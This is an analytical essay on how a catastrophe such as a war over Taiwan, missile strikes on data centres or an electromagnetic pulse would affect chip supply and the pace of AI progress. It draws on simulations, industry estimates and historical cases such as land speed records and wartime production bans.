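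Iranian drone and missile strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Middle East damaged buildings and cut power, and some equipment got wet when crews put out fires. More attacks followed. AWS at first expected repairs to take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

In mid-September, AWS said it could not restore data and computing resources held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. A zone is a group of data centres that AWS separates from the others so that a single accident will not disable them all. The damage in Bahrain extended across several zones, more than the system's designers had planned for, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*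 (2026) confirms that the affected sites were still offline.

AWS is now replacing the infrastructure and has promised only an update "in the coming months". AWS's parent company, Amazon, plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so money was not the main obstacle (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The region remained dangerous for much of this time, and AWS may have preferred to build elsewhere, so six months isn't a measure of how fast a determined company could rebuild.

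Most customers were able to resume work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, because AWS had intact data centres around the world. Customers whose only copy was in a destroyed zone lost their data. A closed AI model could be lost in the same way if its developer keeps few copies of the weights.

| Event | Damage | Restart | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naka earthquake, March 2011 | Machines overturned, buildings sound | 12 weeks | 90% of capacity after about six months |
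| Naka fire, March 2021 | 23 machines, 5% of the clean room | 4 weeks | Full output after 14 weeks |
| Western Digital flood, October 2011 | Plant under 1.8 metres of water | 46 days | A few months for the plant, up to a year for the company |
| AWS in Bahrain, March 2026 | Several zones hit | Not restored by mid-September | AWS replacing the infrastructure |

### Estimates for losing Taiwan's fabs

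Forecasts of how long the world would need to replace Taiwan's chip production vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, cites one report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

A rival could learn to make chips as good as TSMC's within 20 months and still lack the factories to make them in large numbers. The 15-year forecast is for total output, and it assumes that the world loses engineering know-how along with the buildings. TSMC's engineers have learned over years how to get a high yield, meaning that a large share of the chips on each silicon disc work. A new owner with identical machines would have to relearn much of this. Chip factories in other countries also depend on materials and parts from Taiwan,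 so their production would fall too.

Industry figures lie between these extremes. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers would take at least three years and $350 billion. SIA's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), from the same project, estimates that making every region self-sufficient in chips would cost at least $1 trillion upfront. This larger figure includes duplicating existing factories, which would be unnecessary after a war over Taiwan.

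Much of the disagreement is about how many fabs the rest of the world could build at once. If the first new fabs open three years after the war, and the world then adds a fraction c of Taiwan's lost capacity each year, full replacement takes 3 + 1/c years. That is five years if builders add half of the lost capacity each year, and 13 years if they add a tenth. A 15-year recovery corresponds to adding about 8% a year.

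The supply of lithography machines is one limit on how quickly chip factories can be replaced. ASML sold 44 of its most advanced type in 2024. If a war destroyed 150 of them, replacing them would take about three and a half years at that rate, even if no other buyers received any. A shortage of trained staff could be an even tighter limit, since a country can order more machines faster than it can train experienced engineers.

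TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in early 2026 that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that he expected the company's planned 2026 investment of $52 to $56 billion to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. Wei was describing an experienced company in peacetime, so his figure is close to a minimum for competitors building after a war.

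### Arizona, Samsung and Intel

The world would no longer have to rebuild advanced chip production from nothing, because TSMC's first fab in Arizona began making 4-nanometre chips in 2025, using a process advanced enough for Nvidia's AI processors. TechSpot reports that TSMC has committed more than $50 billion to three plants there and, under pressure from the US government, has agreed to add four more by 2028.

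Packaging is still a weak point. Stratechery notes that chips made in Arizona have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. If a war closed that route, the Arizona fab could keep making processors that nobody could finish, as in the earlier example of 20,000 processors and packaging for 5,000. Companies could expand packaging elsewhere, probably faster than they could build leading-edge fabs. Even so, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought in 2025 that the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

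Industry projections from 2024 also suggest a slow change. I-Connect007's *America Projected to Triple Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity by 2032* projects that the US share of world capacity for advanced logic chips, which include AI processors, will rise from zero in 2022 to 28% in 2032. For all chips, SIA's *New Report Projects Positive Impact of CHIPS Act, but Challenges Remain* gives a much smaller increase, from 10% to 14%. Some of the Arizona plants came after these projections, so the figures may prove too low.

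Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States already have advanced fabs. Stratechery places Intel behind TSMC but roughly within reach of it. But a chip designed for one company's process must be adapted before another company can make it, which takes years. Nvidia would have to redesign its products and compete with phone and computer makers for space in the same fabs. If Nvidia and others adapted some designs to Samsung's and Intel's processes before a war, the two companies could help much sooner.

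Developers could also use chips made with older processes. Yadav and Reason suggest that training a leading model on these might cost 10 to 20 times as much as on the newest chips, or even less. A government determined to continue could pay that. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, they would offset the extra cost in two to three years.

China's own fabs could also keep working, since a war over Taiwan would not necessarily damage them. They make less capable chips, but the forum essay points out that their supply would be much harder to cut off than imports from Taiwan. The war's effect on AI would therefore differ between countries, and would depend as much on the size of the surviving industry as on when another chipmaker matched TSMC.

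### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear war could disable electronics far from any explosion. A bomb that goes off high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that can cover much of a continent. The first part lasts less than a millionth of a second and induces high voltages in cables and electronic equipment. A later part lasts minutes, drives currents through long power lines and can overheat transformers.

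In 1962, an American nuclear bomb detonated 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out about 300 street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. A Soviet test over Kazakhstan the same year disabled a 570-kilometre telephone line and reportedly started a fire at a power station. These tests show that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion can damage electrical equipment far away, but the electronics of 1962 could survive higher voltages than a modern server can, because their components were much larger.

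In laboratory tests of newer equipment, a commission set up by the US Congress exposed the electronic control systems that run power grids and pipelines to simulated electromagnetic pulses. It reported in 2008 that every system tested failed in some way. Some parts were physically damaged, while others worked poorly or gave false readings. Rebuilding a grid would therefore mean replacing electronics as well as repairing power lines.

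The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, reached a less alarming conclusion in 2019 after three years of tests and modelling. It found that a single high-altitude explosion could black out a region of several states but would not bring down the whole US grid. The fast pulse could damage the digital relays that protect power lines, but the slow pulse would overheat only a small number of large transformers. Supporters of the commission disputed the study's assumptions about the pulse's strength. An attack with several bombs could also do more damage than a single explosion.

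Neither set of tests shows how many AI chips would survive. Servers have metal cases, and many connections in data centres use optical fibre, which does not pick up electrical surges. Copper cables and power supplies are more vulnerable. A data centre could easily lose its cooling controls and power equipment while most of its processors remained usable.

In that case, the speed of recovery would depend on how soon electricity was restored. Even in peacetime, customers can wait two years or more for a large power transformer, and backup generators at data centres usually have enough fuel for only a day or two. Chips left idle by a long blackout would be available when the power returned.

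### How long installed chips last

Once new chips stop arriving, the number of working chips falls. Processors wear out from heat, repeated warming and cooling, and the slow movement of metal atoms in their wires.

The best-known public figures on chip failures come from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model. In 54 days, faults in the graphics processors or their memory interrupted the run 220 times. Meta was using 16,384 H100 chips, so if each interruption came from a different chip, 1.3% of the chips failed, a rate of about 9% a year. The rate of permanent losses is probably lower, because restarting or resetting a chip can fix some faults. But old chips may fail more often, since Meta's were nearly new.

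Companies that rent out computing power usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. That period reflects when newer hardware becomes a better investment more than when the old hardware fails. Google said in 2025 that it still had AI chips seven or eight years old in full use. Without new supply, owners would have a strong reason to keep chips they would normally replace.

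If a constant share f of the working chips fails permanently each year, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)^t. The table uses 9% and two other rates for comparison.

| Permanent failures per year | Chips left after 3 years | Chips left after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 78% |
| 9% | 75% | 47% |
| 20% | 51% | 17% |

Without repairs, the share of servers lost could be much larger than the share of chips lost. If 9% of chips failed each year, 75% would still work after three years, but only about 10% of eight-chip servers would have all their original chips working. Technicians could combine working parts from several broken machines, and software can sometimes use a server with a missing chip. Technicians would also need fans, pumps, power supplies and network equipment, because a failure in any of these can stop a server whose processors still work.

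Survivors could slow the decline by running chips at lower power, which reduces heat and wear but also makes them slower. Idle chips last longer still, since most forms of wear need heat or an electric current. They store well in a dry room at a steady temperature, but in a flooded or humid data centre, corrosion can destroy connections even when the power is off.

A small amount of new production could stop the decline, because fabs would only need to replace the chips that fail. With a million chips installed and a 9% annual failure rate, that means 90,000 new chips a year. A few surviving fabs in Arizona or South Korea might be able to replace that share of the installed stock if somebody could package the chips. Compute would then stay roughly flat, much as in the earlier calculation for a lab that loses its supply of new chips but keeps its data centres.

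The example below compares such a case with a voluntary pause and with a complete loss of fabs. Before the halt, a million chips are installed and fabs deliver another million every year. Chips in use fail at 9% a year, and the example leaves out the small losses among idle chips.

| What happens during the halt | Chips after 3 years | Chips after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stay idle and fabs keep working | 4 million | 9 million |
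| Chips stay idle and all fabs are lost | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chips stay in use and a tenth of production survives | 1.03 million | 1.06 million |
| Chips stay in use and all fabs are lost | 0.75 million | 0.47 million |

The hardware overhang grows only in the first row. Developers who resumed work after three years would have four times as many chips as before, and the newer ones would probably be faster. In the second row, they would have only enough hardware to recover to the old frontier.

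If all fabs are lost and the surviving chips stay in use, the number of working chips falls, but effective compute can still grow. If 9% of chips fail each year, algorithms have to improve only 1.1-fold a year to make up for the loss. The slowest of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress, from small training runs with fixed budgets, was 1.57-fold a year. If researchers kept finding improvements at that rate, effective compute would grow about 1.4-fold a year. AI could then keep advancing slowly on the remaining chips, and little overhang would build up.

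## Simulations of AI progress after computing power is destroyed

After a catastrophe, chips fail, new ones arrive and algorithms improve at the same time, each affecting the others, and a simulation can track them together. The few existing simulations come from a debate about sabotage. Some strategists think that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because each could damage the other's AI projects first. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear strategy's mutual assured destruction. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, identifies a key assumption, that stopping a project at some observable level of capability would prevent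 smarter AI from following.

A 2026 simulation, whose author Delaney mentored, tests part of that assumption by estimating how long the destruction of compute would delay AI progress. It models attacks by one state on another, but the effect of losing chips can be calculated the same way whatever destroys them.

### From lost chips to lost time

The simulation defines a developer's goal as the effective compute needed to train an AI of a certain level. It uses two levels from the AI Futures Project: an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence. Hardware estimates for the United States and China over time come from a forecast of global compute, divided between countries. Software progress comes from the AI Futures Project's model, in which algorithms improve faster when a developer has more compute for experiments and for AI systems that do research. Hardware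 and software together determine when the developer reaches the goal.

The last step is to remove some of the compute and run the calculation again. The delay is the difference between the two dates. The simulation varies how much compute is lost, whether the supply of new chips is lost too, whether the destruction happens once or continues, and whether the country concentrates its remaining compute in one project.

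Losing compute leaves a developer further from its goal and can also slow its algorithmic progress. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer needs 100 times its present effective compute to reach its goal. If compute grows 2.25-fold a year and algorithms improve 4-fold, effective compute grows 9-fold a year and the developer reaches the goal in 2.1 years. If a catastrophe then removes 90% of existing compute and 90% of all later additions, the developer has to make up another factor of ten. That takes about one more year if algorithms keep improving at the old pace, and longer if they slow down.

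Algorithms probably would not keep improving at their old rate. If research speed depends on the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, it drops to 32% of its old level. Algorithms then improve only 1.55-fold a year, and the developer needs 5.5 years in all. Slower research accounts for more than two thirds of the delay. The simulation's own results for extensive destruction are similar, at roughly one to five years.

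### Why the supply of new chips matters more than the stock

Losing between 50% and 90% of installed chips barely changes the simulated timeline. In the forecast, the amount of compute added grows each year, so new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. Losing the supply chain has a much larger effect, and the longest delay it causes is nearly ten times the longest from losing chips.

A simplified calculation shows why. If installed compute is 1 before the catastrophe and would otherwise grow by a factor G each year, it would reach G^t after t years. If a share d of installed chips disappears but production continues as planned, compute after t years is G^t − d. If the chips survive but production falls by a share d, it is 1 + (1 − d) × (G^t − 1). The table uses G = 2.25 and d = 0.9, and gives compute as a percentage of what it would have been without the catastrophe.

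| What the catastrophe removes | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed chips | 27% | 60% | 82% | 92% |
| 90% of new production | 83% | 50% | 28% | 18% |
| 90% of both | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% of both, then 90% of new chips as they arrive | 8% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

In the first case, compute returns to its old level in less than ten months, and after three years it is only about five weeks behind its original path. In the second case, there is no apparent effect at first, but compute keeps falling further behind and is two years behind its original path after three years.

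The delay caused by destroying fabs therefore depends heavily on timing. A developer three months from its goal would still have 83% of the compute it had planned on. In the simulation, too, losing the supply chain causes the longest delay if it happens early and only a small delay if it happens late, when developers have already installed most of the chips they need. Losing installed chips as well adds little to the longest delay, but it makes late losses more serious because developers then need new chips that the damaged industry cannot supply.

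Continued destruction causes the longest delays. A war lasting several years might keep destroying computing power, but an earthquake or a short war would not. Even so, no loss in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years in any of the scenarios. By then, the simulated AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that a developer can manage with little hardware, and the improvements it has already made survive the loss. The same loss would cause a longer delay if AI systems sped up research less than the AI Futures Project expects.

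In the simulation, AI development slows but never stops, so no backlog builds up. The results can show how long AI would be delayed, but not whether capabilities would jump when development resumed after a complete halt.

### A smaller total and a larger leading project

A country can offset much of a loss of computing power by giving most of its surviving chips to one developer. In the simulation, the leading company receives nine tenths of the country's remaining compute and of whatever the country adds later. It uses all of this for research and training, including the chips that used to serve customers, which at first made up 37% of its best hardware. This nearly cancels the delay from losing both chips and fabs.

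The leading project's compute can grow while the national total shrinks because the project started with only part of that total. Let a be the leader's share of national compute before the catastrophe, r the fraction of that share it used for research, and s the fraction of national compute that survives. Concentrating the surviving compute in the leading project multiplies its research compute by 0.9 × s / (a × r).

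Suppose a country has 1,000 units of compute. The leading AI developer has 250 and uses 63% of them, about 158 units, for research. A catastrophe then destroys three quarters of the country's compute, leaving 250 units. If the government gives the leader 90% of these, or 225 units, and the leader uses them all for research, it has 43% more research compute than before. With the same 90% share, the leader would have as much research compute as before if the country lost about 82% of its compute. If the leader had started with 60% of national compute, that threshold would be only 58%, so giving the leader most of the remaining compute works best in a country with many strong competitors.

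The same leader would also cope fairly well with the combined loss in the table's third row. National compute would fall to a tenth of its planned level, but the leader would still have 57% of its planned research compute. If compute grows 2.25-fold a year, that puts the leader about eight months behind schedule, compared with nearly three years if its research compute had also fallen to a tenth.

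If the catastrophe destroyed fabs but spared data centres, concentrating national compute in the leading lab could put that lab ahead of schedule. Its research compute would immediately rise 5.7-fold, as much as it would normally grow in just over two years. Assuming that its share of national compute would otherwise have stayed the same, it would still have 2.9 times the planned amount after one year and about the planned amount after three. In the simulation, too, the leading lab may end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack if losses are limited to the supply chain.

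A sudden 5.7-fold increase in computing power could move the leading project past the old frontier, even though no idle chips had accumulated. This is the closest the simulation comes to the leap in the overhang argument. The increase would happen only once, and the country's other developers would lose the computing power that the leader gained.

Concentration also has practical limits. The chips come from different manufacturers and sit in different buildings, so a developer could more easily spread experiments across them than use them for one large training run. A company that stops serving customers to free up hardware also loses the revenue that would have paid for new chips, and the government has to replace that revenue.

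### Assumptions that a catastrophe could break

The simulation assumes that a country sticks to its original building schedule whatever happens. Its author expects attacks to discourage investors and insurers, and applies the results to a government that spends whatever it takes to continue. A catastrophe that damaged the wider economy would make such spending harder, so the real delay would probably be longer than simulated.

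Suppose 90% of installed chips disappear, and the country can afford only half of the new chips it had planned to buy. After one year, compute is at 32% of its planned level, instead of the 60% in the earlier calculation. After three years it is at 46%, and it never rises above 50%, so the gap settles at about ten months of growth instead of closing.

The return to trend in the first row of the table is therefore partly an assumption. Adding the original stream of new chips to a smaller stock necessarily makes the missing chips matter less every year. In Stein-Perlman's terms, the simulation uses the catch-up model for hardware. It is good evidence that the effect of a one-off loss of chips fades if the chip industry keeps growing, but it does not show that the industry would keep growing.

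The simulation also leaves the power grid intact. Even in normal times, electricity limits how fast companies can build. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the finances of data centres and found that the time until a site has power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Damage to the grid would therefore lengthen the delay by keeping replacement chips idle and making new sites less attractive to investors.

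Losing AI experts would lengthen the delay further. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that a war could kill, conscript or displace thousands of them, which could plausibly set progress back by years. The simulation removes only compute, so its delays don't account for this loss.

The simulation also simplifies by assuming that algorithmic improvements bring the same gains at every amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the largest gains depend on scale, so the simulation probably underestimates both the delay while chips are scarce and the speed of the recovery once they return.

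The simulated delays could also be too long. A frightened government might spend more on AI than private companies had planned to, and new chips would then arrive faster than forecast.

The 2026 war with Iran is a mild test of the assumptions about funding and power. It mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas normally passes, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas. Even so, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) predicted that chip production would continue even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. Power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs, and governments short of electricity would probably cut off other industries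 first.

Existing data centres should also keep running, since electricity for an Nvidia H100 chip costs about $1,000 a year and renting the chip out brings in more than $15,000. Planned data centres are more vulnerable. Epoch AI thought a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could end some projects in Europe and Asia. It also expected the Gulf states to invest less. Their tens of billions of dollars a year are significant but small compared with total AI spending, which was approaching $1 trillion a year.

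These estimates support the simulation's assumptions for a regional war that spares the fabs. Amazon's continued heavy spending after the strikes on its Gulf data centres also fits those assumptions. But Epoch AI explicitly excluded a wider war and a severe economic crisis, the cases where funding would be most likely to fail.

### AI 2027 with an invasion of Taiwan

A forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, makes a simpler calculation for a war that destroys Taiwan's fabs but spares data centres elsewhere. It starts from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In May 2025, OpenBrain has nearly nine times as much compute as DeepCent. OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, while DeepCent's grows fivefold.

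In the post's scenarios, China invades Taiwan in March or November 2026. Both dates have passed without an invasion, but the calculation still illustrates the effects of losing Taiwan's chips. After the invasion, the US and China have only domestically made chips, and the supply of new chips to American AI companies falls by a factor of 12 to 18. The US government may respond by giving OpenBrain its competitors' compute, which would multiply OpenBrain's compute by 2.5.

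Nobody knows how strongly progress depends on compute, so the post uses two alternative rules, with monthly progress proportional either to compute or to the square root of compute. The company reaches its goal, AI systems that greatly speed up research, when its monthly progress adds up to a fixed total.

The post is mainly about which country would lead, but its formulas can also be used to calculate the delay for OpenBrain alone. The times below are counted from May 2025 and are new calculations using the first rule and an 18-fold drop in supply.

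| Invasion | OpenBrain gets its rivals' compute | OpenBrain keeps only its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28 months |
| March 2026 | 28 months | 45 months |
| November 2026 | 25 months | 34 months |

Without a merger, the earlier invasion delays OpenBrain by 17 months and the later one by about six. Under the square-root rule, the delays are about 12 and five months. With a merger, the earlier invasion barely delays OpenBrain under the first rule, and the later one brings the goal forward by about three months. As in the larger simulation, the loss of fabs matters most when it comes early, and concentration can outweigh it. The two results are only partly independent, because both calculations build on forecasts from the AI Futures Project.

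The post's conclusions about the race are less certain. Under the first rule, if China invades in November 2026, DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain 33 months after the start if OpenBrain gets no extra compute, and after 41 months if OpenBrain does get extra compute. Under the second rule, OpenBrain keeps its lead unless China steals one of its models. If China steals a model and invades in March 2026, the lead shrinks to three months, which would leave OpenBrain little time to slow down for safety work.

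However, the code behind these results keeps DeepCent's compute growing fivefold per year after the invasion. That is hard to reconcile with the post's assumption that both countries lose their supply from Taiwan. The larger simulation's author expects China to suffer too, since it depends heavily on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips. If Chinese growth also slowed, DeepCent would need longer to catch up, or might never catch up.

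Economic trouble could matter more than either rule. According to the post, any problem in the American economy that slowed OpenBrain after an invasion could end the United States' lead. The post's calculation does not include a recession, so the delays in the table are best read as assuming that the country lost its chip supply but was otherwise unaffected.

### Whether a war would speed AI up or starve it

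Both calculations depend on what governments want after a catastrophe. If they believe AI will determine who wins a war, they have a reason to pay for data centres that private investors would abandon, and to give scarce chips to the strongest developer. Delaney thinks the United States might continue AI development in hardened underground sites, or spread training across many places, even while under attack. On this view, a war could shorten the delay, and after a limited loss it could even make the most advanced AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would.

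*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* argues the opposite. War can interrupt trade, destroy power plants and reduce demand for products that contain chips, which would leave chipmakers without the income to build new fabs. Armies may also take compute away from AI research by running existing models, for example to analyse satellite images or plan supplies, on chips that could have trained better ones. A government fighting for its survival may prefer a tool it can use immediately to one that might be ready in two years.

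Which effect is stronger probably depends on the size of the economic damage and on what leaders believe about AI. A rich country can afford to replace some lost data centres, but not if it has also lost its ports and much of its electricity, however much its leaders want advanced AI. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Leaders who share that doubt would have little reason to put AI research ahead of missiles or food.

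A pandemic or an accidental disaster creates no enemy to race against, so the military motive would be weaker and economic damage would matter more. This makes the simulated delays more likely to be too short. The extra time might also be more useful for safety research. The simulation's author expects a country under attack to put its AI projects under military control and focus on capabilities that could defeat the attacker, with little attention to safety. Researchers recovering from a natural disaster would not face that pressure, though they might have few chips for studying the models they were trying to make safe.

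## Past interruptions: other technologies and Chinese AI developers

No catastrophe has halted AI development, and simulating the destruction of chips cannot show how engineers, investors and governments would behave once work resumed. History offers some evidence. Wars and bans have interrupted other technologies while their most important components kept improving, and American export controls have kept Chinese AI developers short of the best chips since 2022.

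### A search through several hundred graphs

In work for AI Impacts in 2023, Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. He used the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track the cost and output of a technology over time, and AI Impacts' own 21 case studies of sudden progress, most of which chart record performance. Together, these sources gave him several hundred graphs.

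He looked for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend line. Where he found something similar, he checked the causes. A case counted as an overhang only if something outside the technology had stopped its progress and better inputs drove the growth that followed. Inputs are the things a technology most depends on, such as chips for AI or engines for cars. Only land speed records met both conditions, and even they never quite returned to trend.

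The graph that most resembles an overhang shows the capacity of optical fibre, which rose, paused, climbed quickly back to its trend and then followed it for at least another decade. But the pause came from the technology itself. Most new generations of fibre systems needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also advanced in waves, because each design eventually stopped improving and physicists had to invent another. AI could follow a similar pattern without any catastrophe, if existing methods stopped improving and somebody found a better one.

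Heninger also considered bans that governments later reversed. During Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, industry generally became more efficient and other countries kept producing alcohol, so American brewers and distillers might have sold much cheaper drinks when they returned. He found no usable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that prices had collapsed.

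The survey is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests. Most of these technologies probably were never halted suddenly by something external while their inputs kept improving, and Heninger doesn't say how many were. If only five were, one partial overhang among them would not mean that overhangs are especially rare. Annual data can also hide a halt of a few months. Heninger's observation that growth was no faster after many pauses than before them is more informative than the shortage of graphs that show an overhang. He concluded that an overhang in AI is plausible but should not be the default expectation.

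### Land speed records

On 23 August 1939, nine days before the Second World War began, the British driver John Cobb set a land speed record of about 368 miles per hour over one mile. The war then turned industry to other work, including the development of jet engines for aircraft, which eventually made much higher land speed records possible.

| Date | Record over one mile | Engine |
|---|---|---|
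| August 1939 | 368 mph | Two piston aircraft engines |
| September 1947 | 394 mph | Two piston aircraft engines |
| August 1963 | 407 mph | Jet |
| October 1964 | 537 mph | Jet |
| November 1965 | 601 mph | Jet |
| October 1970 | 622 mph | Rocket |
| October 1983 | 633 mph | Jet |

Cobb set the 1947 land speed record in the same car he had driven in 1939. Between 1922 and 1939 the record had risen by about 13.6 mph a year, and at that rate it would have been close to 480 mph by 1947. The first attempt after the war beat the old record by 7% but was still far below the trend.

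Private buyers had little access to jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. The American driver Craig Breedlove built a three-wheeled car, Spirit of America, around an engine from an F-86 fighter. It handled so badly in 1962 that he had to add a stabiliser and a front wheel that could steer. He broke Cobb's record the following year, but the official motoring federation did not recognise his because the engine did not drive the car's wheels. The rules changed in December 1964.

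By then the land speed record was rising extremely fast. In October 1964 three drivers raised it from 413 to 537 mph within 25 days. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, progress accelerated from 1.8 mph a year just before these runs to 164 mph a year through 1965. The first jet record did not break with the earlier trend, but the third and fourth did, each adding as much speed as 12 or 13 years of progress at the previous rate.

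The record jumped past the old frontier but did not return to trend. Extending the 1922–1939 trend line to late 1965 gives a record of about 725 mph, but the actual record was 601 mph. That was about nine years behind the trend after a 24-year interruption, so k, the share of a pause that becomes lasting delay in Stein-Perlman's models, was about 0.4. The growth then stopped. By 1983 the record was almost 25 years behind the same line, though cars might not have stayed on it anyway, since driving near the speed of sound brings new difficulties.

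The case supports the idea that an input can accumulate and later cause a leap, but the circumstances were unusual. Aircraft makers had their own reasons to improve jet engines and did not need racing drivers as customers. The leap came 18 years after the war ended, partly because record attempts were a hobby for a few people with limited money. Heninger thinks somebody would have built a jet car earlier if land speed had mattered more, and that progress would then have been smoother. AI developers have far more money and would probably put a stock of new chips to use much sooner.

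Heninger saw no catch-up growth, however, after an earlier interruption in the same series, even though engines had improved during that gap too. Nobody set a new record between June 1914 and May 1922, a period that includes the First World War. Several of the record-breaking cars of the 1920s had large aircraft engines, among them the American Liberty engine of 1917.

### Objections to the survey

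A reader at AI Impacts suggested that many technologies never develop a hardware overhang because their progress depends on research into the technology itself. AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper regardless of what happened in frontier AI development. If so, most of Heninger's graphs are poor comparisons for AI, and the few technologies that depend heavily on one input should be given more weight. The objection is much weaker after a catastrophe, because a war that destroys fabs also stops compute from getting cheaper.

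Another reader proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 almost stopped battleship construction, but aircraft and their engines improved throughout the treaty years. When the United States rearmed, it built many aircraft carriers. By the reader's count, which treats a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one, American carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War.

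Heninger found something like an overhang in the warship tonnage data for the American navy and possibly the Italian one, but not for other major powers. A naval specialist then persuaded him that the data were unreliable, because they mix warships with support ships and some figures appear to be wrong by a factor of ten. The specialist also argued that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, whether or not a treaty had earlier limited construction.

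Increased spending can explain most of the naval expansion, so the expansion is weak evidence of an overhang. It does illustrate a different danger, which is that if a halt in AI development ended because of a war, governments might spend far more on AI than before, and progress could accelerate even if no chips or ideas had accumulated.

### Why overhangs may be rare, and what changes without a law

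Heninger offers three explanations for the lack of overhangs, and he wrote all of them with regulation in mind.

Bans tend to last. The coalition that passed a ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has become poorer and less influential. When a ban does end, the rules that follow are often stricter than those that preceded it. In 1974, American biologists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed the work after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, but under guidelines that remain stricter than the rules before the suspension.

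Heninger's explanation mostly fails for an involuntary halt, because a halt caused by a pandemic or an earthquake can end without legislation. Governments can also remove emergency restrictions quickly. The United States ended its wartime ban on making television sets within about two months of the announcement of Japan's surrender. The halt could still end gradually, as power stations and factories reopened one by one, which would limit any sudden jump in AI capabilities. Heninger's explanation would apply in full if people blamed AI for the disaster and banned further development.

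He also argues that new technologies depend on hype. After a ban, investors worry that a technology may never pay off and put their money elsewhere, and students choose other careers. Capital can return soon after the ban ends, but rebuilding a skilled workforce takes longer. A catastrophe would not damage confidence in the same way, because a flooded data centre would not suggest that AI was a dead end, and people could still see what AI can do by using the surviving models. But a deep recession would leave investors without money whatever they thought of AI, and a ten-year halt would leave a generation of students without experienced researchers to teach them. This explanation therefore mostly does not apply to a short halt, but in a long one the field could lose its money and staff even if confidence in AI survived.

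Heninger's remaining explanation, which other critics of the overhang argument share, is that a halt reduces demand for the input. Very fast cars made up practically none of the market for jet engines, so demand for the engines barely fell when drivers stopped breaking records. AI, by contrast, was already one of the main markets for graphics processors when Heninger wrote, and it now brings in most of Nvidia's revenue.

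This explanation applies to almost any catastrophe that halts AI development, and if the catastrophe damaged fabs, supply would fall as well as demand. A government could prevent the fall in demand by buying the chips itself, but it would probably want them for AI, and development might then continue. A hardware overhang could therefore build up during a short pandemic, while chip makers still had orders to fill, but is unlikely to do so over several years.

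The cost of American nuclear reactors was falling in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Heninger points out that even enthusiasts for deregulation hope to return to 1960s costs, and do not predict that costs would fall to where the old trend would have taken them by now. The equivalent for AI would be a recovery to the old frontier after a pause ends.

### Civilian production in the Second World War

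Wartime production bans resemble an involuntary halt more closely than Prohibition does. Governments ordered them only because of the war, and people expected them to end with it. The American bans on civilian cars and television sets also left designs and tools intact, while military work improved some of the technologies both industries used.

American carmakers built their last civilian cars in February 1942, then switched their factories to tanks, aircraft parts and engines. Ford restarted civilian production in July 1945 and its competitors followed. Most 1946-model cars were 1942 designs with new grilles and trim, because the companies had kept their old tooling and could sell everything they made with it. The largest manufacturers introduced their first completely new post-war designs for 1948 and 1949. Some had more powerful high-compression engines that needed better petrol, which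 refineries had learned to produce in large amounts for military aircraft. Wartime progress in fuel production therefore improved cars about four years after civilian production restarted.

The War Production Board stopped the manufacture of television sets for consumers in April 1942 and allowed it again in October 1945. A few stations continued broadcasting, and the government cut their required minimum from 15 hours a week to four. Only several thousand American households had a set when the ban began.

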